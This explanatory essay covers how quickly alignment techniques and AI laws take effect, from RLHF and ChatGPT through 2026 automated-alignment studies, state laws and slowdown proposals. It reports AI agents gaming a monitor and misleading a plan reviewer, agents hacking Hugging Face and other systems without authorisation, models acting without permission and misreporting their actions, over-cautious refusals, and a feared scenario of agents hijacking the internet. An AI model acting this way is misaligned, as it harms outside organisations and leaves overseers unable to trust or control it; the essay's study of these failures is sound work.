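Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by giving it a numerical reward for doing well. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used people's judgements instead. Their method has three steps, which run at the same time:

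1. The system acts, and the software records short clips of its behaviour.
2. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the system trains to earn high scores from it.

The reward model gives the two clips total scores r₁ and r₂, which determine how likely it thinks a person is to prefer the first:

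**Chance of preferring the first clip = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)**

Equal scores give a predicted probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of three points gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made.

People had to judge less than 1 percent of what the system did. They needed between fifteen minutes and five hours to teach it most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks in the study. In about an hour, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, even though it was unclear how to write a reward for that task by hand.

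After other researchers had used the method to train models that summarise text, OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, its large language model from 2020. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests and ranked the model's answers. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate the written answers, then trained it against a reward model based on the rankings. The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3 to the full-size GPT-3.

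OpenAI made these models the default for its business customers in January 2022. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this as the first time OpenAI had applied its alignment research to its product. Customers could try an early version from January 2021, but that version had learned only from written answers, not from comparisons. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, having trained it with the same methods except for slight differences in data collection (OpenAI, 2022).

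The table gives the chance that a technique published today would reach each stage before transformative AI if it moved at the same speed. As before, the chances are interpolated from Ord's forecast and from Kokotajlo's forecast as Ord reported it.

| Stage | Years after the 2017 paper | Ord | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT becomes the default (January 2022) | 4.6 | 82% | 47% |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | 5.5 | 77% | 43% |

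Part of the delay came from waiting for a suitable model to use the technique on. Once GPT-3 existed, customers had a version trained on human preferences within two years. It also helped that Paul Christiano and Jan Leike worked on both papers and that OpenAI employed the researchers who built InstructGPT. Outside researchers would have had to persuade the company first. The typical delay is probably longer, because this is a successful case and leaves out techniques that no company adopted.

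### What human preferences can't teach

OpenAI traced several of ChatGPT's faults to its training. The model sometimes gave plausible but false answers, partly because the reinforcement learning had no source of truth. Training it to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. It was wordy because the trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

InstructGPT learned the preferences of a particular group of contractors, who agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. In most cases it also followed instructions that could lead to harm.

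Learning from preferences depends on a person recognising the better of two results. That is easy with a backflip, but much harder with a long piece of software that might contain a hidden flaw. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work on existing systems did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman ones. The method was ready in time for ChatGPT, but it may not be good enough for transformative AI.

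The technique may not even have made the long-run future safer. It made language models much more useful, and so more profitable to build. A longtermist who thinks faster AI development is dangerous has to weigh that effect against whatever the technique added to safety, and nobody knows which is larger.

### Automated researchers

AI systems now do some alignment research themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that, with very little human help, reduced faults such as sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). The most detailed test so far came in August from researchers at Anthropic and UC Berkeley.

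In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one fault at a time to fix in a small open model. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy, power seeking and making up facts. Other agents first surveyed the published research. Each team member then proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained the model for about thirty minutes on one chip. The agents could read one another's results before trying again, and each team had up to 48 hours.

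A separate program scored the methods on three to five public tests per fault. It measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score each method closed, and combined the results with a geometric mean, which made it hard to score well by improving on a single test. A method that closed 81 percent of the gap on one test and 1 percent on another would score 9 percent, compared with 41 percent for an ordinary average. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test questions, and a method scored nothing if it clearly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

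According to Anthropic's summary, the teams closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents did not know about. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large.

### The comparison with 28 people

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas, which Chen's team then carried out. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

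An idea from a human cost up to $1,200 at $150 an hour. Five agents at about $4 an hour each cost roughly $130 over 6.4 hours, not counting the computers used to train the models.

According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20 percent. But the human figure is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best of those proposals.

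The human researchers also could not see a result and try again, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates it. If 150 methods were equally good, the top score would still exceed their true performance by about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. With about four human ideas per fault, the same effect adds only about one standard deviation. The success on unseen tests shows that the gains are not all noise, but the margin over the human researchers is uncertain. Chen and colleagues also do not treat the two results as a direct comparison.

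In a further experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Within about 60 hours, training on the data it chose had closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but Sonnet was optimising for the same simulated audits that produced the final score, and those audits covered only the ten faults.

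The researchers also note that their tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use, that the methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured, and that they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive later training on other tasks. The last is a serious gap, because later training quickly erased the compassion for animals that Brazilek and Tidmarsh had taught a small model. Anthropic's blog published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better.

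### Faster results, and work that AI overtakes

Researchers may now be able to find fixes within days for faults they can already measure. Companies can also adopt new safety tests quickly. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what its user authorised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI published this result in early September, less than two months after the break-in.

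It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from lessons learned in July. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that not observing failures doesn't show that a model is reliable across settings. Later that month, OpenAI found that the next version was worse at staying within its limits.

The same speed makes some research started today less valuable. A five-year project begun now will finish in late 2031, after Greenblatt's median date for AI systems to do all AI research and development. By then AI could probably do the same work much faster. For a human researcher, Greenblatt's date may be a more important deadline than the arrival of transformative AI, for which Ord's median date is 2038.

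*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* offered a way around this, since AI systems could pick up and complete an unfinished research agenda. Chen and colleagues ran something close to a test of that idea, comparing 30 runs that started from a human researcher's proposal with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

But agents in both groups had read the published literature, presumably written almost entirely by people. When the researchers removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29 to 21 percent. This single run suggests, only weakly, that a body of published work can help later AI systems even if one more idea, developed in a day on a well-studied problem, does not. A new research agenda on an unstudied problem might help more, but the experiment didn't test that.

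### Choosing the problems and checking the answers

People still did a good deal of the work in the August study. They picked the ten faults, checked that the tests measured them, and decided which side effects would disqualify a method. The choice of tests mattered a lot, because when agents optimized against only one test, their improvements did not carry over to other tests.

Some dangerous faults have no test because they are new, or too rare in today's models for anyone to have studied them. Agents that learn by raising a score can't work on these faults until a test exists. Other faults may appear only when a system works on its own for days, so each experiment would take far longer than thirty minutes. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than general ability, where feedback is easier to get. If so, automated research could widen the gap that alignment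 researchers are trying to close.

Checking is even harder when no test can settle whether the work is correct. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how automated research could go wrong even without deliberate sabotage by the AI doing it. The AI might produce a convincing case that the next system is safe, but with a critical mistake that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The developers would then go ahead with false confidence, which may be worse than knowing they had failed.

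The August study had an easier version of this problem. Its monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. The agents often revealed what they were doing in their written reasoning, but later models may not.

There is a good reply to the claim that AI will soon make human alignment researchers unnecessary, but it applies to some of them more than others. AI will probably outperform a researcher who plans to spend three years on a better fix for sycophancy. Researchers who can turn a vague worry into a reliable test, or find the mistake in a persuasive safety argument, become more useful as the number of automated results grows. It is unclear how long that will last, since AI systems may learn to do these things too.

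### Research aimed at the wrong kind of system

As Ord warned, targeted research can finish on time but address a kind of AI that nobody builds any more, and this risk grows with every year before transformative AI arrives. If there were a 10 percent chance each year that developers moved to an approach for which a given technique was useless, the technique would have an 81 percent chance of still being relevant after two years, 28 percent after twelve (the average case on Ord's forecast) and 12 percent after twenty. The 10 percent is invented, but any constant rate would produce the same pattern of decline.

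The history of learning from preferences is mildly reassuring about whether alignment methods can transfer to new kinds of systems. Christiano and colleagues tested it on game-playing AIs and simulated robots, and it later worked on language models, which are very different. It could transfer because it requires only that people can compare two results. Methods that edit a particular model's internals, as some of the agents' fixes for jailbreaks did, seem less likely to transfer to such different systems.

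Researchers can respond by working on general methods, or by working on current systems and changing direction when those systems change. Ouyang and colleagues defended the second approach because researchers can quickly learn what works by experimenting on real models. This approach suits short timelines, because today's systems are then a fair guide to the dangerous ones. On longer timelines, a method developed for current systems is more likely to become obsolete, though a researcher who has spent five years on it will have gained skills that may carry over to the next method.

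### Whether companies will use it

An alignment technique helps only if AI companies adopt it, and they are competing with one another. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the burden of making a model safer, such as extra computing power or lost performance. Ouyang and colleagues warned that companies might not adopt a technique with a high tax, but the tax was low for their own model, InstructGPT. Its final training took less than 2 percent of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3, and they found a way to avoid most of the loss in performance on other tasks. Customers also preferred InstructGPT, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to use the technique.

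Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 suggests how strong that pressure is. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, the company promised to pause development if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level of dangerous ability. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0. Firstpost reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

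According to the new policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the latest models. This may well be true, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep building. Any developer that believed its rivals were worse could use the same argument to justify almost any risk.

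OpenAI's decision seven months later points the other way. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. In tests, the model had sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report its actions accurately. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become less "lazy", or less likely to give up on a hard task. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

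So a company under heavy competition held back a more capable model because of an alignment test. But the sacrifice was limited, since OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra and customers have their own reasons to avoid an assistant that misreports its work. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had also paused training its most capable systems after a separate incident, but by then it had resumed training and had cut off their internet access.

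The two decisions are compatible. OpenAI accepted a delay of weeks to one product after seeing a specific fault, while Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop, whatever its rivals did, for as long as safety required. They suggest that companies will use alignment techniques that are cheap or improve the product, and will accept short delays when a test finds something clearly wrong. They give much less reason to expect any company to bear a long delay alone.

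This affects the earlier comparison between a three-year targeted project and a twelve-year reform, which have 90 and 50 percent chances of being in time on Ord's forecast. Suppose the project's technique has a 70 percent chance of suiting the systems that matter and, if it does, a 50 percent chance of being used by every important company. The project's chance of helping falls to about 32 percent. If the reform has a 30 percent chance of improving how society handles AI when it is in time, its overall chance is 15 percent. With these invented figures the project is still more likely to help, but 50 percent would be much too high for a technique that would delay companies by months, unless a law or an agreement makes their rivals wait as well.

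## AI legislation and the calls for a slower pace

A law that makes every AI developer wait is targeted work, because it deals with one known danger. But it has to get through the same kinds of legislatures and ministries as a general reform like the Welsh one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Some AI laws have been very slow, while others have taken less than two years.

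### How long AI laws take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, had to follow its rules from August 2025. The Commission could not enforce those rules until August 2026, 5.3 years after the proposal, when it gained the power to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Wales took four years to get from its first programme for public bodies to duties in force.

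The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, are taking even longer. The first of them were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. The later date is more than seven years after the law was proposed.

The Commission's 2021 text had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the negotiations. The drafters did not foresee which kind of AI would matter most, an example of the nearsightedness Ord warned about. Starting early still helped, because if the Commission had waited for ChatGPT before proposing anything, it would have started 19 months later and legislators would have had no bill to amend.

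American states have moved faster. The table gives the chance that a law starting today and moving at the same speed would reach the same stage before transformative AI. The chances are again interpolated from Ord's forecast and from Kokotajlo's forecast as Ord reported it.

| Law | Counted from | Counted to | Years | Ord | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | Enforcement powers, August 2026 | 5.3 | 78% | 44% |
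| EU AI Act, last high-risk duties | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2028 | 7.3 | 67% | 37% |
| California's SB 53 | Introduction of its predecessor, SB 1047, February 2024 | In force, January 2026 | 1.9 | over 90% | 71% |
| New York's RAISE Act | Introduction, March 2025 | In force, January 2027 | 1.8 | over 90% | 73% |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Senate committee hearing, April 2026 | First audits, January 2028 | 1.7 | over 90% | 75% |

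The Illinois figure understates the delay, because compulsory audits were proposed before the Illinois law. California's SB 1047 would have required them from January 2026. Counting from the introduction of that bill, annual audits of the largest developers will have taken 3.9 years to become mandatory, about as long as the Welsh duties.

Even the quick laws may be too slow if AI matches top experts before 2028, as the AI Futures Project thinks it may. Illinois doesn't require developers to hire their first auditor until 1 January 2028.

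### What decided the state laws

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it covered models based on their cost and size, regardless of how risky their use was. OpenAI and other companies had also opposed the bill. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, a new bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The new law kept the requirements for safety plans and incident reports but left out the audits, which were the strongest part of SB 1047.

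New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois then built on both laws.

Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously and that only five senators voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The companies would have preferred a federal law, but OpenAI told the senators that matching state laws could set a national direction. TechNet, an industry coalition, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards.

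Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Trump administration also strongly opposed state laws of this kind. Their comparison shows that Illinois could copy much from the California and New York laws. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, and California gives them 15 days.

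The annual audit is the main addition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois developers must also run an anonymous reporting process for staff and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The people who worked on SB 1047 probably influenced later laws even though their own bill failed, because copying a law is quicker than inventing one. Advocates still helped shape the Illinois bill. Dougherty names Scott Wisor, policy director of the group Secure AI, as one of them.

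Wisor himself described its main weakness, which is that the auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, and a company could follow a poor framework perfectly and still release something dangerous. Welsh public bodies similarly filed the right reports without changing their decisions. The Illinois penalties are also small. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, or 0.2 and 0.6 percent of revenue for the smallest company the audits cover.

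Congress could override these state laws before the first audit. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on advanced AI, would have barred states from adding requirements on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. In November one of the bill's two authors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would override only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that she had not yet published the text.

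### The response to the 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI agents run by several developers got into outside organisations' computer systems without authorisation. The reaction from governments and the public is a rough test of the claim that AI outcomes depend on healthy institutions.

OpenAI reported its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July and later acknowledged that the agents had hacked other websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, which its head, Dario Amodei, considers less severe. A parliamentary hearing in Australia discussed the matter.

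Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. But as Broadband Breakfast points out, it covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. It probably would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which began during a test of an unreleased model. By late November the bill was still in committee.

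Other bills were moving slowly too. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month senators were negotiating a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state laws, and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

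The White House acted sooner, but without legal force. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

- **Controls.** Each company monitors its models during training and use, and tries to ensure that they do not hack into other systems.
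- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This person or organisation checks them again.
- **A board committee.** Its members receive both sets of findings and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." If the companies keep their word, the outside check could still begin as much as fifteen months before the one in Illinois.

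A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. Trump and Xi Jinping were due to take the agreement further at a summit on 18 and 19 November. An investor quoted in The Straits Times said the channel's usefulness would depend on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end. A Brookings Institution researcher thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

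Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that incoming leaders have promised to investigate AI companies, and that more than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus. The caucus plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. But some future committee chairs are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers.

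None of the federal proposals had become law by late November, as Tam notes in *United States*, a survey of the new requirements. Four months after the first disclosure, the only binding American laws written for advanced AI were state laws.

### Specialists and general institutions

Much of the response came from people who had worked on AI for years. Amodei could propose in September that companies bring in outside evaluators because organisations such as METR already existed, and by November Anthropic had begun working with some. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft that predated OpenAI's disclosure. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's draft bill, which developed a framework that the company had published the same month. The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act had probably also done much of their drafting in advance, since two days is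 very little time to write a bill.

General institutions also mattered. A parliament can call witnesses on any subject, and journalists who investigate governments and companies can investigate an AI developer. Ordinary diplomacy helped, since Trump and Xi agreed on their AI channel during a state visit that also dealt with trade.

The fastest binding action of the year was taken under a general law. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of a model that officials judged to have similar capabilities. Export controls existed long before these models, so officials did not have to wait for Congress. But the government also needed people who could judge what the models could do, and several countries have created AI institutes since 2023 for this kind of work, so the episode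 supports both broad and targeted work.

Other parts of the response are just as hard to classify as broad or targeted. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. OpenAI may have disclosed its agents' break-in partly because of that law, because it expected journalists to find out, or because its staff thought disclosure was right. The law came from specialists working through an ordinary legislature.

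The election is weak evidence that the public is concerned about AI safety. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Because the question combined the two, some of those voters may have had mainly data centres' use of electricity and water in mind. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

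Congress may act first on exports of AI chips to China, for reasons that have little to do with the incidents. A scandal involving the head of the chipmaker Nvidia increased support for adding chip restrictions to the yearly defence bill. Specialists had already prepared the restrictions, and Lau and colleagues list several bills whose wording lawmakers could reuse.

Separating the two influences would require comparing similar countries, some with AI specialists but weak general institutions and others with the reverse. Nobody has such a comparison for 2026. Without help from longtermists, courts, newspapers and elections would still have existed, but far fewer people would have been ready to investigate AI agents or draft rules for them. This favours adding specialists. But the obstacles left at the end of the year were mostly general ones, such as divided government and rivalry between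 committees, so a person who already knows how to get a bill through Congress might now add more than another evaluator.

### Proposals to slow down

People may be able to change when transformative AI arrives. So far, we have considered only whether slow work will produce results before then.

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

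Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the employees who signed the letter were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. He counted 1,224 signatures and strongly supports the request. A slowdown needs a way to measure how fast companies are advancing and to check that none is cheating. The signatories thought the world did not yet have one, and the tools would take time to build.

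In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and said the Hugging Face break-in had convinced him that a more capable but no better aligned group of agents could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

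His plan has three steps. Companies first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks that if a slower pace gained "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels, developers could use the time to greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers had no models capable enough to learn from.

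Critics object to the plan for different reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not think the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could protect its lead. That is a good reason to let governments set the limits, but it doesn't reduce the danger.

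Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes another difficulty, a prisoner's dilemma in which each company does better by refusing to slow down, whatever its rivals do, although all would be better off if all slowed down. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. Evaluators inside each company would make cheating easier to detect but would not remove the incentive to cheat, so a slowdown would also need penalties, which probably means a law. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei concedes that laws take time while AI advances quickly, and he wants companies to start voluntarily.

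Governments were less enthusiastic about a slowdown. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. Amodei's conditions partly explain the Chinese reaction, because he wants to keep advanced chips from China and insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. Without Chinese participation, a slowdown could therefore last only as long as the American lead allows.

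Romero also mentions readers who think pacing is far too little and people should stop developing AI altogether. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that it would delay cures for diseases and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. The essay, published in November, proposes a federal law with five elements, including embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely.

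The sooner transformative AI would otherwise arrive, the more companies would have to slow down to delay it by a given amount, so delay is hardest to achieve on the short timelines where people want it most. If it would otherwise arrive in two years, delaying it by two more would require companies to work at half speed from now until it arrives. If it would otherwise arrive in five years, they could achieve the same delay by working at about 71 percent of normal speed.

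### What two more years would add

If a slowdown delays transformative AI by two years, whatever its original arrival date, a five-year project will finish before it arrives as long as AI would otherwise have taken more than three years. Based on Ord's published percentiles, the delay raises the chance of finishing in time from 80 to 90 percent.

Kokotajlo's forecast requires the same logarithmic interpolation as some of Ord's figures in the table. On his forecast, the five-year project's chance rises from 45 to 58 percent.

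| Time to effect | Ord: no delay | Ord: two-year delay | Kokotajlo: no delay | Kokotajlo: two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 90% | over 90% | 58% | 90% |
| 5 years | 80% | 90% | 45% | 58% |
| 12 years | 50% | 56% | 26% | 30% |
| 20 years | 40% | 42% | 15% | 17% |

The five-year project gains only if AI would otherwise have arrived three to five years from now. A slowdown that companies agree on next year could still help in those cases, but the companies would have less time to achieve the two-year delay. Ord's forecast may already include some chance of a slowdown, in which case the table overstates the gain.

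A delay would help each unfinished project only modestly, but it would help all of them. Suppose a thousand useful projects each need five more years. On Ord's forecast, a two-year delay would let about a hundred more of them finish in time. Few people could raise the chance of such a delay by one percentage point, but someone who did would add one finished project on average, which might be as much as they could achieve by running a project themselves.

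Many of those projects could be broad. A forecasting tool that government offices need five years to adopt, or a reform of how a ministry uses scientific advice, becomes more valuable if AI governance delays transformative AI. Broad and targeted work are then partly complements, so progress in one is a reason to do more of the other. Broad work may also help targeted work, because governments that trust one another and can enforce their own laws are better able to agree on a slowdown.

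The table shows that a short delay helps the slowest broad work less. It raises a twenty-year reform's chances by only about two percentage points on either forecast, but raises the three-year project's by 32 points on Kokotajlo's. A short delay therefore makes quick projects more attractive compared with slow ones. It would take a ten-year delay, at least five times what Amodei hopes for, to raise the twenty-year reform's chances to 56 percent on Ord's forecast or 30 percent on Kokotajlo's.

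More time also has costs, which Taylor and MacAskill weighed when they compared arrival dates. They estimated that a delay of a few years from an early date probably improves the outcome. But both rated arrival in 2045 below arrival in 2035, so a longtermist who accepts their estimates should not assume that every further year helps.
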